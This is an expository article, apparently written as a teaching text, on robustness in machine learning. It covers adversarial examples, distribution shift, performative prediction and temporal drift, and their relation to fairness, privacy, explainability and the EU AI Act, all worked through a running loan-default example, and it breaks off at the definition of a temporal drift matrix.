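# Robustness in machine learning: its interactions with fairness, privacy and transparency, and the problem of training on past data

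## What robustness and the other principles of trustworthy AI require

Robustness in machine learning is the degree to which a model maintains its performance when someone perturbs its inputs or when the data distribution changes. Governments and researchers group it under "trustworthy AI" with other properties, usually fairness between groups of people, privacy for those whose records were used in training, and transparency about how a model reaches its decisions.

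A machine learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts these parameters until the function's outputs fit the known outcomes of past cases. Everything the model captures therefore comes from the past, but people use it on future cases. In *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Intersectionality*, Cresswell (2025) criticizes researchers for mostly studying the properties of trustworthy AI one at a time. Each property has its own definitions and tests.

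### A lender's model

Suppose a lender holds the records of 10,000 finished loans. For each borrower it knows three things from the day of the application: the debt ratio (monthly debt payments as a share of income), the number of missed payments in the past two years, and the years spent in the current job. It also knows the outcome $y$, which is 1 for a default and 0 for a loan repaid. From these records it trains a model that estimates the probability of default:

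$$f_\theta(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},\qquad z=-3+4\,(\text{debt ratio})+0.8\,(\text{missed payments})-0.1\,(\text{years in job})$$

The four numbers in $z$ are the parameters, written together as $\theta$. The lender refuses anyone whose estimated risk exceeds 20 percent. An applicant named Ana has a debt ratio of 0.40, one missed payment and four years in her job. Her $z$ is −1.0 and her estimated risk is 27 percent, so the lender turns her down.

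Training finds the parameters by way of a loss, a number that grows as the estimate gets further from what happened. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true outcome. If the model put the risk of default at 10 percent, a repaid loan costs 0.105 and a defaulted one costs 2.303. Training looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss over the $n$ past loans:

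$$\hat\theta=\arg\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f_\theta(x_i),y_i)$$

The usual search method, stochastic gradient descent, takes a small batch $B$ of loans at a time. For each loan it computes the gradient $g_i$, the direction in which changing the parameters would raise that loan's loss fastest, and then it takes a small step of size $\lambda$ the opposite way:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\lambda\,\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i\in B}g_i$$

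The lender wants a low loss on future applicants. In *Position*, a paper on conflicts between the goals of trustworthy AI, Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026) write accuracy as the expected loss $\mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim\mathcal D}[\ell(f(X),Y)]$, where $\mathcal D$ is the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes behind the observed data. The average loss over 10,000 past loans is a good estimate of this expected loss if past and future loans are independent draws from the same $\mathcal D$. The lender has reasons to doubt that they are. The outcome of a three-year loan is known only after three years, so the newest complete record describes someone who applied three years ago. The lender also has outcomes only for people it approved. Minimizing the average loss on past loans does not penalize a pattern that held for those borrowers but fails for future ones.

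### Reliability, attack and shift

Reliability means performing as required over a stated period and under stated conditions. The lender might require the model to be right on 85 percent of applications for a year, provided that applicants resemble past ones and don't falsify their documents. Robustness concerns how the model performs when those conditions fail. They can fail because someone deliberately violates them or because circumstances have changed, and the two cases call for different tests.

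Take the deliberate case first. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly and on purpose so that the model gets it wrong. Imagine an applicant with exactly Ana's figures who will in fact default, so that refusal is the correct decision. Missed payments come from a credit bureau and the applicant cannot touch them. The debt ratio and the job history come from documents, and a small lie in each might pass: five percentage points off the debt ratio, two years added to the job. With those changes $z$ falls from −1.0 to −1.4, the estimate drops to 19.8 percent, and the lender approves the loan. In general the attacker solves

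$$x^{\dagger}=\arg\max_{x\in\mathcal B(x_i,r)}\ \ell(f_\theta(x),y_i)$$

where $\mathcal B(x_i,r)$ is the set of permitted alterations, often a ball of radius $r$ around the true input. For the lender's simple formula the answer is immediate: push every feature against its weight as far as the limit allows. A deep neural network has no such shortcut, and the attacker has to search.

Adversarial training puts these altered inputs into the learning step. In the version Cresswell gives, the gradient for each case comes from $x^\dagger_i$ instead of $x_i$:

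$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\lambda\,\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i\in B}\nabla_\theta\,\ell(f_{\theta_t}(x_i^{\dagger}),y_i)$$

The program must search for the worst alteration again at every step, because which alteration is worst depends on the model's current parameters. The usual measure of the result is robust accuracy, the share of inputs the model still classifies correctly under the strongest tested alteration within the limit. This figure may be too high, since a better search may find an alteration that the first one missed. It also counts alterations that lead to refusal as well as those that lead to approval, though few applicants would falsify their papers to be refused.

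Robustness to distribution shift needs no attacker. A recession arrives, or a competitor takes the safest customers, and the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes in use is no longer the one in training. Binkyte and colleagues express the requirement as a bound on the loss across a family of distributions $\mathcal D_e$, one for each environment $e$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim\mathcal D_e}[\ell(f(X),Y)]\le c\quad\text{for every } e$$

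Somebody has to specify which environments belong to the family. The lender can list a recession and a rise in interest rates, but it is much less likely to have listed a government order that suspends loan payments for six months.

Researchers typically measure either kind of robustness by comparing a model's accuracy on unaltered test data with its accuracy on altered or shifted data, and they count a smaller gap as better. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) describes this practice and points out that a model can look more robust under one accuracy metric than under another. In the lender's case, suppose that 15 percent of applicants would default and that the model is right about 87 percent of applicants in normal conditions, 81 percent in a recession and 70 percent under attack. A model that approved everyone would be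 right about 85 percent, and its gap under attack would be zero because forged payslips could not change its decisions. A robustness figure therefore means little without the level of accuracy and the kind of error behind it.

### Fairness, privacy and explanation

Binkyte and colleagues propose that the remaining principles are related to robustness because each requires the model's behavior to stay stable under some change. For fairness, the change is in a person's group, and for privacy, it is in a single training record. Explainability fits less neatly, because it requires both stability under irrelevant changes and an intelligible response to relevant ones. The scheme helps distinguish the definitions, but it describes fairness a little loosely, because the two standard criteria below compare groups as they are and do not require working out what would have happened had Ana belonged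 to another group.

Write $A$ for group membership and $d=1$ for an approval. **Demographic parity** requires equal approval rates:

$$P(d=1\mid A=a)=P(d=1\mid A=b)$$

**Equalized odds** requires equal approval rates among people with the same true outcome:

$$P(d=1\mid Y=y,A=a)=P(d=1\mid Y=y,A=b)\quad\text{for } y=0 \text{ and } y=1$$

Repayment is the favorable outcome, so the case $y=0$ compares true positive rates (the share approved among applicants who would repay) and the case $y=1$ compares false positive rates (the share approved among applicants who would default).

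Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for a loan, and 900 would repay in the first group and 800 in the second. In both groups, the model approves 90 percent of the applicants who would repay and 30 percent of those who would not, so equalized odds holds exactly.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 810 of 900 | 720 of 800 |
| Would default, approved | 30 of 100 | 60 of 200 |
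| Approval rate | 84% | 78% |
| Share of decisions that are right | 88% | 86% |

Demographic parity fails by six points. To restore it, the lender would have to approve more people in the second group or fewer in the first. Equalized odds would then no longer hold, unless the lender approved good and bad risks at the same rate, which would make the model pointless. The two measures conflict because the groups repay at different rates, and a better model would not change that. Even a perfect one would approve 90 percent of the first group and 80 percent of the second. The last row gives a third measure, accuracy disparity, which Cresswell defines as the largest difference in accuracy between any two groups, and which is two points here. In practice, the lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it has to estimate half of the table to check equalized odds.

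Privacy has a stricter definition than the others. **Differential privacy** is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change what a training procedure outputs. Let $M$ be a training procedure with some randomness in it, and let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ by one record, say the 10,000 loans with and without that of a past borrower named Ben. The procedure is $(\epsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every set $S$ of possible trained models and every such pair of datasets,

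$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\epsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

A small $\epsilon$ gives a strong guarantee. If a result had a 10 percent chance without Ben's record, its chance with the record is at most 11.1 percent when $\epsilon=0.1$ and 27 percent when $\epsilon=1$, plus the small allowance $\delta$ in each case.

DP-SGD is the standard way to get such a guarantee, and it changes the ordinary training step in two places. It shortens ("clips") each loan's gradient to a maximum length $C$, and it adds random noise $\xi$ from a normal distribution:

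$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\lambda\left[\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i\in B}\mathrm{clip}_C(g_i)+\frac{\sigma C}{|B|}\,\xi\right]$$

Suppose the gradients of four loans in a batch all point the same way, with lengths 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 6. The last belongs to a borrower who looked safe but defaulted. In ordinary training, that loan supplies 85 percent of the step. Clipping at $C=1$ shrinks its gradient to 1 and its share to 48 percent. With a noise level $\sigma$ of 1, the noise added to the average has a standard deviation of 0.25, while the clipped average gradient has length 0.525. A batch of 1,000 would reduce that standard deviation to 0.001, which is one reason private training works better with large batches. Each step weakens the privacy guarantee, so $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ grow as training goes on.

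Differential privacy is meant to stop attacks such as **membership inference**, in which an attacker tries to tell whether a given record was in the training data. Models tend to fit their training cases better than new ones, so in the simplest form of the attack, the attacker feeds in Ben's details and outcome and guesses "member" if the loss is below some threshold $\tau$, that is, if $\ell(f_\theta(x),y)<\tau$. If the lender specializes in people with bad credit, a correct guess suggests that Ben has bad credit. Differential privacy limits every attack of this sort, because the models that lead the attacker to guess "member" form one of the sets $S$ that the definition covers. If the attacker would wrongly flag Ben 1 percent of the time when his record is absent, then at $\epsilon=1$ the attacker can flag him at most 2.7 percent of the time, plus $\delta$, when it is present. At $\epsilon=8$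 the multiplier is almost 3,000, so this inequality rules out nothing at that false alarm rate. As Cresswell notes, a failed attack does not show that a model is safe, since a stronger attack might succeed.

**Model inversion** is an attempt to recover the contents of the training records. The attacker searches for the input to which the model gives the highest probability of a chosen label, $\hat x=\arg\max_x P_\theta(y\mid x)$, hoping that it resembles real training data. With the three-feature credit formula, this yields only an exaggerated bad borrower, with enormous debts and no time in the job. If the lender also runs a network that recognizes customers by their faces, each label is a single person, and the reconstruction may be a recognizable portrait.

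Transparency ranges from keeping records to telling people that they are dealing with a machine. The part with a technical definition is the explanation of single decisions, which takes two main forms. **Feature attribution** assigns each input a share of the result. For a linear score, the share can be the input's weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average, $w_j(x_j-\bar x_j)$. If the average applicant has a debt ratio of 0.25, 0.5 missed payments and six years in the job, that applicant's $z$ is −2.2. Ana's is 1.2 higher, of which her debts account for 0.6, her missed payment for 0.4 and her shorter job history for 0.2. Complex models have no such weights, so LIME, a widely used method, fits a simple linear model to the complex one's behavior close to the case and reports the simple model's weights. These are informative only as far as the simple model matches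 the complex one there, a property researchers call fidelity.

A **counterfactual explanation** states the smallest change to the case that would have altered the decision. With $\mathrm{dist}$ as some measure of distance between applications, it solves

$$\min_{x'}\ \mathrm{dist}(x,x')\quad\text{subject to}\quad f_\theta(x')\le 0.20$$

If distance counts only changes in debt, Ana's answer is a debt ratio of just over 0.30 instead of 0.40. This answer becomes recourse when the lender offers it to her as advice on how to get a better decision. Recourse also requires that she be able to make the change and that the lender still honor it when she comes back.

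### Where the list comes from, and what binds anyone

The grouping of these principles owes much to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by an expert group that the Commission appointed. The guidelines, published in April 2019, set out seven requirements: human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, adopted its AI principles a month later and revised them in 2024. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework for voluntary use in 2023. All three documents include robustness or reliability alongside fairness, privacy and transparency, and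 none has legal force.

NIST is the most direct about conflicts between the principles, telling organizations to expect trade-offs and weigh them in context. The 2019 guidelines cover such conflicts under accountability, where developers are expected to identify tensions between requirements and document how they settled them. The OECD's principles are brief statements of aims and include no procedure for settling a conflict.

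The EU's AI Act of 2024 turned part of this into law. *Article 15*, as published on the European Commission's website, requires high-risk systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently on all three throughout their lifecycle. Nolte and colleagues show that the Act classifies these problems differently from the research literature. Its robustness paragraph deals with unintended errors and faults, so it covers the lender's recession. The Act puts adversarial examples under cybersecurity, although the 2019 guidelines had treated resistance to attack as part of technical robustness. It requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, which is stricter than the "resilient" it uses for attacks. The Act does not define consistent performance. Nolte and colleagues suggest that it could mean low variance in measured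 accuracy or robustness over time, though a consistently mediocre model would also meet that definition.

The Act also addresses how its requirements interact. The risk management rules on the European Commission's *Article 9* page require measures that take account of the requirements' combined effect and strike "an appropriate balance" between them. The technical documentation listed in the European Commission's *Annex IV* includes decisions about "any possible trade-off" made in meeting the requirements. A lender would therefore have to record its decisions about trade-offs, but the Act does not specify how large a trade-off is allowed.

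None of this binds the lender yet. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its bans on certain practices and its rules for general-purpose models already apply. The duties for high-risk systems were due in August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III and in August 2027 for AI built into regulated products. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union postponed both dates in an amending regulation, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), partly because technical standards were late. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for the Annex III uses and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The National Law Review, a legal news outlet, lists credit assessment among the uses with the earlier date. The amended Act also exempts most high-risk systems already in use before the relevant date,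 unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A private lender that puts its model into service in 2027 and does not significantly change the design could therefore keep using it outside these rules, even as its data become older.

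## How future conditions can differ from training data

If a lender puts a model into service in 2027, its expected accuracy will be different in 2030 only if the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes, $P(X,Y)$, has changed. How much the change harms accuracy depends on which part of the distribution changed.

*Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of software that predicts how students will answer, sets out the usual classification of distribution shifts. It starts from the two ways of factoring the joint distribution:

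$$P(X,Y)=P(Y\mid X)\,P(X)=P(X\mid Y)\,P(Y)$$

In covariate shift, $P(X)$ changes but $P(Y\mid X)$ stays the same. For example, different people apply for loans, but each kind of applicant is as likely to default as before. In label shift, $P(Y)$ changes but $P(X\mid Y)$ stays the same. Defaults become more or less common, but defaulters and repayers each resemble those in the past. In concept drift, also called concept shift, $P(Y\mid X)$ itself changes, so the same kind of applicant is now more or less likely to default.

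### Three ways for defaults to rise

Suppose the lender also records whether each applicant is salaried or self-employed. For simplicity, this example ignores the other inputs. In the training data, 80 percent of borrowers are salaried, and 5 percent of them default. The other 20 percent are self-employed, and 20 percent of them default. The overall default rate is $0.8\times5\%+0.2\times20\%=8\%$, and the model learns each group's default rate.

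Now a rival bank wins over many of the salaried customers, leaving them as half of the lender's total. The overall default rate rises to 12.5 percent. This is covariate shift, and the learned default rates of 5 and 20 percent for the two groups are still right. The lender will lose more money than it planned, but it has no reason to distrust the model.

In an example of concept drift, the mix of applicants stays the same and a slump in freelance work doubles defaults among the self-employed. Overall defaults rise to 12 percent, nearly the same as in the previous example, but the model still puts a self-employed applicant's risk at 20 percent when it is 40 percent.

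Under pure label shift, the overall default rate changes, but the share of self-employed borrowers stays the same among defaulters and among those who repay. In the training data, those shares were 50 percent (4 of every 8) and 17.4 percent (16 of every 92). If overall defaults rise to 12.5 percent, every 100 borrowers include 6.25 salaried and 6.25 self-employed defaulters, while 72.3 salaried and 15.2 self-employed borrowers repay. The default rate is then $6.25/78.5$, or about 8 percent, for the salaried and $6.25/21.5$, or about 29 percent, for the self-employed.

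| | Training | Covariate shift | Concept drift | Label shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share self-employed | 20% | 50% | 20% | 21.5% |
| Salaried default rate | 5% | 5% | 5% | 8% |
| Self-employed default rate | 20% | 20% | 40% | 29% |
| Overall default rate | 8% | 12.5% | 12% | 12.5% |
| Overall rate the model predicts | 8% | 12.5% | 8% | 8.2% |

Label shift also makes the model's group rates wrong, but by Bayes' rule it multiplies the odds of default in every group by the same factor, here 1.64. Multiplying the model's predicted odds by that factor would therefore correct them for every group. Concept drift can change the odds by different factors in different groups.

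Which of these shifts is plausible depends partly on what causes what. Label shift suits problems in which the outcome produces the inputs, as a disease produces symptoms. An outbreak makes the disease more common without changing its symptoms. According to *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015), one influential definition restricts covariate shift to problems in which the inputs determine the outcome. In lending, a borrower's job comes before the default, so a pure label shift would be fairly unlikely.

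*Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) lists a further category, sub-population shift, in which only the proportions of groups in the population change. The classification also depends on what the lender records. If employment is one of the model's inputs, the rival bank's success is a covariate shift and does no harm. If the lender never recorded employment and gives everyone a risk of 8 percent, the same event is concept drift for its model, because applicants with identical recorded inputs now default 12.5 percent of the time.

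### What the lender can see before outcomes arrive

The lender waits three years for outcomes, but applications come in every day. After the rival's success, the lender would notice within weeks that the self-employed share of applicants had risen from 20 to 50 percent. After the slump, the applications would look exactly as they did before, so the lender could not detect the change from any number of them. In the label shift, the self-employed share moves by 1.5 percentage points, and the lender would need about 3,000 applications for that change to reach two standard errors.

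If the lender knew that it faced pure label shift, it could estimate the new default rate from even this small change. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) gives a method that works because, under label shift, any fixed classifier produces the same mix of outputs within each true class as before. Here employment itself can serve as the classifier. If $\pi$ is the new default rate, the self-employed share must be $0.5\pi+0.174(1-\pi)$, so a share of 21.5 percent gives a $\pi$ of about 12.5 percent.

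If the lender assumes covariate shift instead, the same 21.5 percent implies a default rate of 8.2 percent. Nothing in the applications favors one answer over the other. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove more generally that someone with complete knowledge of the old distribution and the new inputs can work out an arbitrary classifier's new accuracy only if a further assumption determines the new $P(Y\mid X)$. The lender can sometimes rule out an assumption by common sense. For example, a half-and-half mix could come from pure label shift only if every applicant were going to default.

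### Temporal shift and harder data

Temporal shift is distribution shift that occurs over time. It may be a covariate shift, a label shift, concept drift or a mixture, because the term does not specify which factor changed. Distribution shift can also occur without any passage of time, as when a lender starts using its model in a neighboring country on the day it finishes training.

Terms for these changes are not settled. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, use "concept drift" for any change in the joint distribution that affects a model's predictions, whatever its cause, and reserve "temporal distribution shift" for changes caused by the passage of time. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) notes that the broad use of "concept drift" is common in research on data streams. A claim that a method "handles concept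 drift" may therefore cover only an easier case, such as a change in the mix of customers.

Iovine and colleagues also point out that performance can fall over time either because the model is out of date or because the newer cases are harder for any model. Raw loss figures can mislead about which has happened, since the lender's model has a higher loss when it is still correct than when it is out of date. Its average logarithmic loss, the loss used in training, is 0.26 on the training population. Under the half-and-half mix it rises to 0.35, although no model that sees only employment could do better there. When self-employed defaults double, it rises only to 0.31, and a freshly trained model would still have a loss of 0.29.

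To separate the two explanations, Iovine and colleagues divide the old model's accuracy in a later period by the accuracy of a model trained on that period. They illustrate the problem with American high school yearbook portraits, which models classify as male or female. Portraits from 1955 to 1964 form two fairly distinct clusters, but the clusters increasingly overlap in later decades. Comparing the two models requires outcomes from the later period, so the lender could do it only in retrospect.

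### Reweighting and overlap

Covariate shift is the case for which theory has most to offer. Write $p_S$ for the distribution of inputs in the old data (the source) and $p_T$ for the distribution in use (the target). The average of any quantity $g$ over the new population equals a weighted average over the old one:

$$\mathbb{E}_T[g(X,Y)]=\mathbb{E}_S[\delta(X)\,g(X,Y)],\qquad \delta(x)=\frac{p_T(x)}{p_S(x)}$$

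The identity holds because $p_S$ cancels and $P(Y\mid X)$ is the same on both sides. For the half-and-half mix, each salaried loan gets a weight of $0.5/0.8=0.625$ and each self-employed loan a weight of $0.5/0.2=2.5$. The weighted default rate in the old records is then 12.5 percent, which is the correct rate for the new mix, and the lender can calculate it without any new outcomes.

Reweighting doesn't always improve the model itself. Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, note that training without weights still finds the true relation as data accumulate, if the model's formula can represent it. This applies to a model with a separate rate for each group, but a model with one rate for everybody can't represent the true relation, and the weights change its answer from 8 to 12.5 percent.

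Weights also matter when testing a model. In one simulation, Sugiyama and colleagues fitted a straight line to a curve, with training inputs centered on 1 and test inputs centered on 2, and had to choose how strongly to weight the training points. When they chose by ordinary cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the training data as a test, the average squared error on the test inputs was 0.356. When they also weighted the held-back points, the error fell to 0.077, close to the 0.069 they could have reached by using the test outcomes to choose.

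Weighting increases the variance of the average because a few heavily weighted records can dominate it. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) shows that a larger average squared weight means a smaller effective sample. With weights of 0.625 and 2.5, the lender's 10,000 loans give an estimate about as precise as 6,400 unweighted loans would. If only 1 percent of past borrowers had been self-employed, each of those 100 loans would have a weight of 50, and the effective sample would be about 400 loans.

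One remedy is to use $\delta^\lambda$ with an exponent $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, which pulls extreme weights towards 1 but introduces some bias. The best exponent depends on things the lender doesn't know, such as how far wrong its formula is, so Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, combine models fitted with several exponents instead of picking one. The lender also has to estimate the weights from applications, but much of the existing theory, according to *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026), assumes that they are bounded or known exactly.

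Reweighting also requires overlapping support, meaning that every kind of applicant in the new population must have had some chance of appearing in the old one. Suppose app-based delivery riders begin applying to a lender that has never lent to one. Calculating their weight would mean dividing by zero, and the lender has no past outcomes for such riders to reweight.

Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that without overlap between the old and new populations, even the usual measure of concept drift is not well defined. That measure averages the difference between old and new outcome rates over the inputs, but the old data contain no app riders, so their old default rate could be any number. Chen and Xia instead match the new population to the old one by optimal transport, which moves one distribution onto another with the least total distance,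 and compare outcomes across the matched pairs. A rider might be matched mostly with self-employed couriers. If the model and the loss change only gradually as their inputs change, the extra error on the new population is at most a multiple of the distance moved plus a multiple of the difference in outcomes across pairs. The lender can estimate both the distance and the difference in outcomes, but for the latter it needs some riders whose loans have finished.

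### How much theory can guarantee

A well-known result covers shifts of every kind. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider a classifier $h$ chosen from a set $\mathcal H$ of yes-or-no rules. Leaving out a term for sampling error, they prove that its error on the target is bounded by

$$\epsilon_T(h)\le\epsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12\,d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}(D_S,D_T)+\lambda,\qquad \lambda=\min_{h'\in\mathcal H}\,[\epsilon_S(h')+\epsilon_T(h')]$$

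Here $\epsilon_S(h)$ is the error on the source, which the lender knows. The middle term is the largest change, from source to target, in how often two rules in $\mathcal H$ disagree. The lender can estimate it from applications alone, in practice by training a classifier to tell old applications from new ones. The last term, $\lambda$, is the combined error of the single rule that does best on both populations together. It includes that rule's error on the target, so measuring it requires target outcomes.

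Four rules use employment alone: they predict default for nobody, for the self-employed, for the salaried, or for everybody. Predicting default for nobody is wrong 8 percent of the time on the old data. When self-employed defaults double, the middle term is zero and $\lambda$ is $8+12=20$ percent, so the bound is 28 percent, while the true error is 12 percent. When the mix changes to half and half, the middle term is 30 percent and $\lambda$ is 20.5 percent, so the bound is 58.5 percent, while the true error is 12.5 percent. The bound holds both times but is loose, and it is about twice as large for the change that left the model's estimates correct. The lender would also have needed the new default rate to compute the bound, and that rate is what it wanted to find out.

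*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that assuming covariate shift does not make the unmeasurable term unnecessary. Even if $P(Y\mid X)$ is the same in both populations and the two input distributions are almost indistinguishable using the rules in $\mathcal H$, any learning method without target outcomes can fail badly. In the paper's construction, source and target inputs lie on alternating points of a line. No input appears in both populations, so the assumption that each input keeps its outcome rate is true but does not help predict target outcomes.

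The same paper contains two cases that should worry anyone who reweights by default, because the old records and new inputs are identical in both, yet reweighting helps in one and hurts in the other. Training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the outcome is always 1 except between, say, 0.7 and 0.9, where it is 0. The model must predict 1 below some cutoff and 0 above it, and all new inputs lie above 0.9. Ordinary training puts the cutoff at 0.7, which misclassifies only the top tenth of the training inputs, so it predicts 0 for every new input. Weighted training counts only that top tenth, so it predicts 1 for every new input. If outcomes above 0.9 are still 1, weighting turns a model that is always wrong on the new inputs into one that is always right. If they have changed to 0, weighting does the reverse.

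No method can guarantee accuracy if the future may differ from the training data in any way. A model that classifies 92 percent of cases correctly would classify only 8 percent correctly if every outcome were reversed. Any fixed model's accuracies in those two futures add up to 100 percent, so no method can guarantee better than 50 percent in both. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) concludes that no learner can be robust to arbitrary changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes. In *Temporal Generalization* (2025), Madaan, Chopra and Cho make the same argument about changes over time. None of the methods they tested for combining or extrapolating past models consistently beat using the latest one.

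A guarantee therefore has to rest on an assumption about the shift or on new outcomes. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, calculate how many new outcomes are needed for models that may answer with a set of labels, such as "repay or default", when they are unsure. Always giving both labels is safe but useless to the lender. Suppose the lender wants sets that include the truth for at least 90 percent of defaulters and 90 percent of repayers, and wants to be 95 percent confident that both figures hold. By the paper's formula, it needs at least 42 finished loans of each kind before the method can do better than always including a label. If 8 percent of borrowers default, it needs about 525 finished loans to get 42 defaults. Setting an accurate threshold for including a label takes more loans, and halving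 the tolerated error requires roughly four times as many.

### When decisions change the data

So far the changes have come from outside. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study predictions that alter the outcomes they are meant to predict. Their opening example is a bank that judges an applicant risky and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They write $D(\theta)$ for the distribution that results from using a model with parameters $\theta$, and define the performative risk as the model's expected loss on the data it brings about:

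$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

Performativity causes shift and can change any of the factors. Higher interest changes $P(Y\mid X)$. Applicants who adjust their paperwork to suit the model change $P(X)$, and they also change $P(Y\mid X)$ if their ability to repay has not improved. Some predictions are self-defeating. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes that the purpose of predicting an illness may be to prevent it. The idea is older than machine learning. A later survey with the same main title, *Performative Prediction* (2023), begins with work by Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon in the 1950s.

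The usual response to shift is to retrain the model, but when predictions affect outcomes, retraining changes the data again. Suppose 20 percent of self-employed borrowers would default at the basic interest rate, and each percentage point of estimated risk raises the true default rate by a quarter of a point because the lender charges more interest. If the lender estimates 20 percent, 25 percent default. If it retrains and estimates 25 percent, 26.25 percent default. The next round gives 26.56 percent, and further retraining brings the rate to about 26.67 percent, where the estimate matches the outcome it produces. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable.

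They prove that retraining converges to a unique stable model if $\varepsilon<\gamma/\beta$. Here $\varepsilon$ measures how far the data move when the parameters change, $\gamma$ measures how strongly the loss curves around its minimum, and $\beta$ measures how quickly its gradient can change. With squared error, the interest example has $\varepsilon=0.25$ and $\gamma/\beta=1$, so retraining converges. If each point of estimated risk added more than one point of true risk, each round of retraining would raise the estimate until it reached 100 percent.

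A stable model is not always the best one. In the interest example, the stable estimate has an expected squared error of 0.196. An estimate of 15 percent has a lower error, 0.189, even though 23.75 percent of borrowers would then default. The error is lower because the lower estimate makes credit cheaper, so fewer people default and their outcomes are easier to predict. A lender that minimized performative risk would therefore announce a default rate it knew was too low.

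Perdomo and colleagues also simulated credit scoring on a real dataset, with applicants who altered inputs such as their number of open credit lines to lower their estimated risk. With repeated retraining, the model stopped changing within a few rounds when inputs were hard to alter, but never settled when they were easy to alter. The researchers chose the formula for the applicants' reactions, so the simulation illustrates the theorem but isn't evidence about real borrowers. The theory also assumes that the same model always produces the same data, which rules out outside changes such as a recession between retrainings.

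### Several shifts at once

A pandemic could cause more than one of these kinds of change at once. If it brought the half-and-half mix and also doubled defaults among the self-employed, overall defaults would rise from 8 to 22.5 percent. The change of mix alone would have added 4.5 points and the doubling alone 4, so the remaining 6 points come from the two happening together. The lender would see the new mix in its applications, reweight its records and expect 12.5 percent. Because the covariate shift was visible, the lender would have a reason to think it had dealt with the problem.

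Other effects would be harder to classify. If the government suspended loan payments, the count of missed payments would stop rising for people who could not pay, so the same count would mean something different. Recorded defaults would fall or come later even as borrowers' finances got worse. If the lender responded by refusing more self-employed applicants, its next training set would contain fewer of the cases most useful for improving the model.

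*Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* documents a milder case from a large American online retailer. The company trained a model to predict which new customers would not buy again within a year, using people who first bought between January and September 2012. In October 2012 it launched a "buy one, get two free" promotion, far more generous than its earlier discounts of at most 20 percent. It then used the model on customers who arrived from October 2013 onwards. The probability that a neural network rated a random departing customer as more likely to leave than a random returning one fell from 0.729 to 0.676.

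The article reports both covariate shift and concept drift. When the researchers plotted all the customers' features, the later customers fell in a largely separate region. Large discounts sent by email had been associated with customers leaving, but among the later customers they were associated with staying. The researchers found this reversal by comparing two models trained on different customers, so some of it may reflect differences between the two groups. The fall in ranking accuracy cannot be divided between the two shifts, and the later customers may simply have been harder to predict. The company discovered the fall only after it learned which customers had stayed or left.

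## How much accuracy models lose over time

The online retailer's model lost about five points of ranking accuracy, but one measurement of one model doesn't show whether such a loss is typical or would have kept growing. Researchers need dated records and a test that keeps them in chronological order to find out.

### Why a random split hides the loss

Researchers usually shuffle their records, train on most of them and test on the rest. If the lender does this with applications from 2020 to 2023, a model tested on an application from March 2022 will have trained on others from February and April 2022. The test therefore measures how well the model predicts outcomes within the period it was trained on, but the lender needs to know how well it will predict them for later applications.

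*LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) describes an early case from handwriting recognition. In a competition run by NIST, Census workers wrote the training examples and high school students wrote the official test examples. Systems that made errors on less than 1 percent of held-back Census writing did substantially worse on the students' writing. The computer scientist Yann LeCun later created MNIST, which became a standard dataset, by including both groups of writers in both the training and test data. This made comparisons between algorithms fairer, but MNIST scores no longer measured how a system trained on one group would do on the other.

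### The drift matrix

A test that keeps the dates divides the data into periods, trains one model on everything up to the end of each period, and scores every model on every period separately. Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, call the resulting grid a temporal drift matrix:

$$M_{ij}=\mathrm{perf}(f_i,\mathcal D_j)$$

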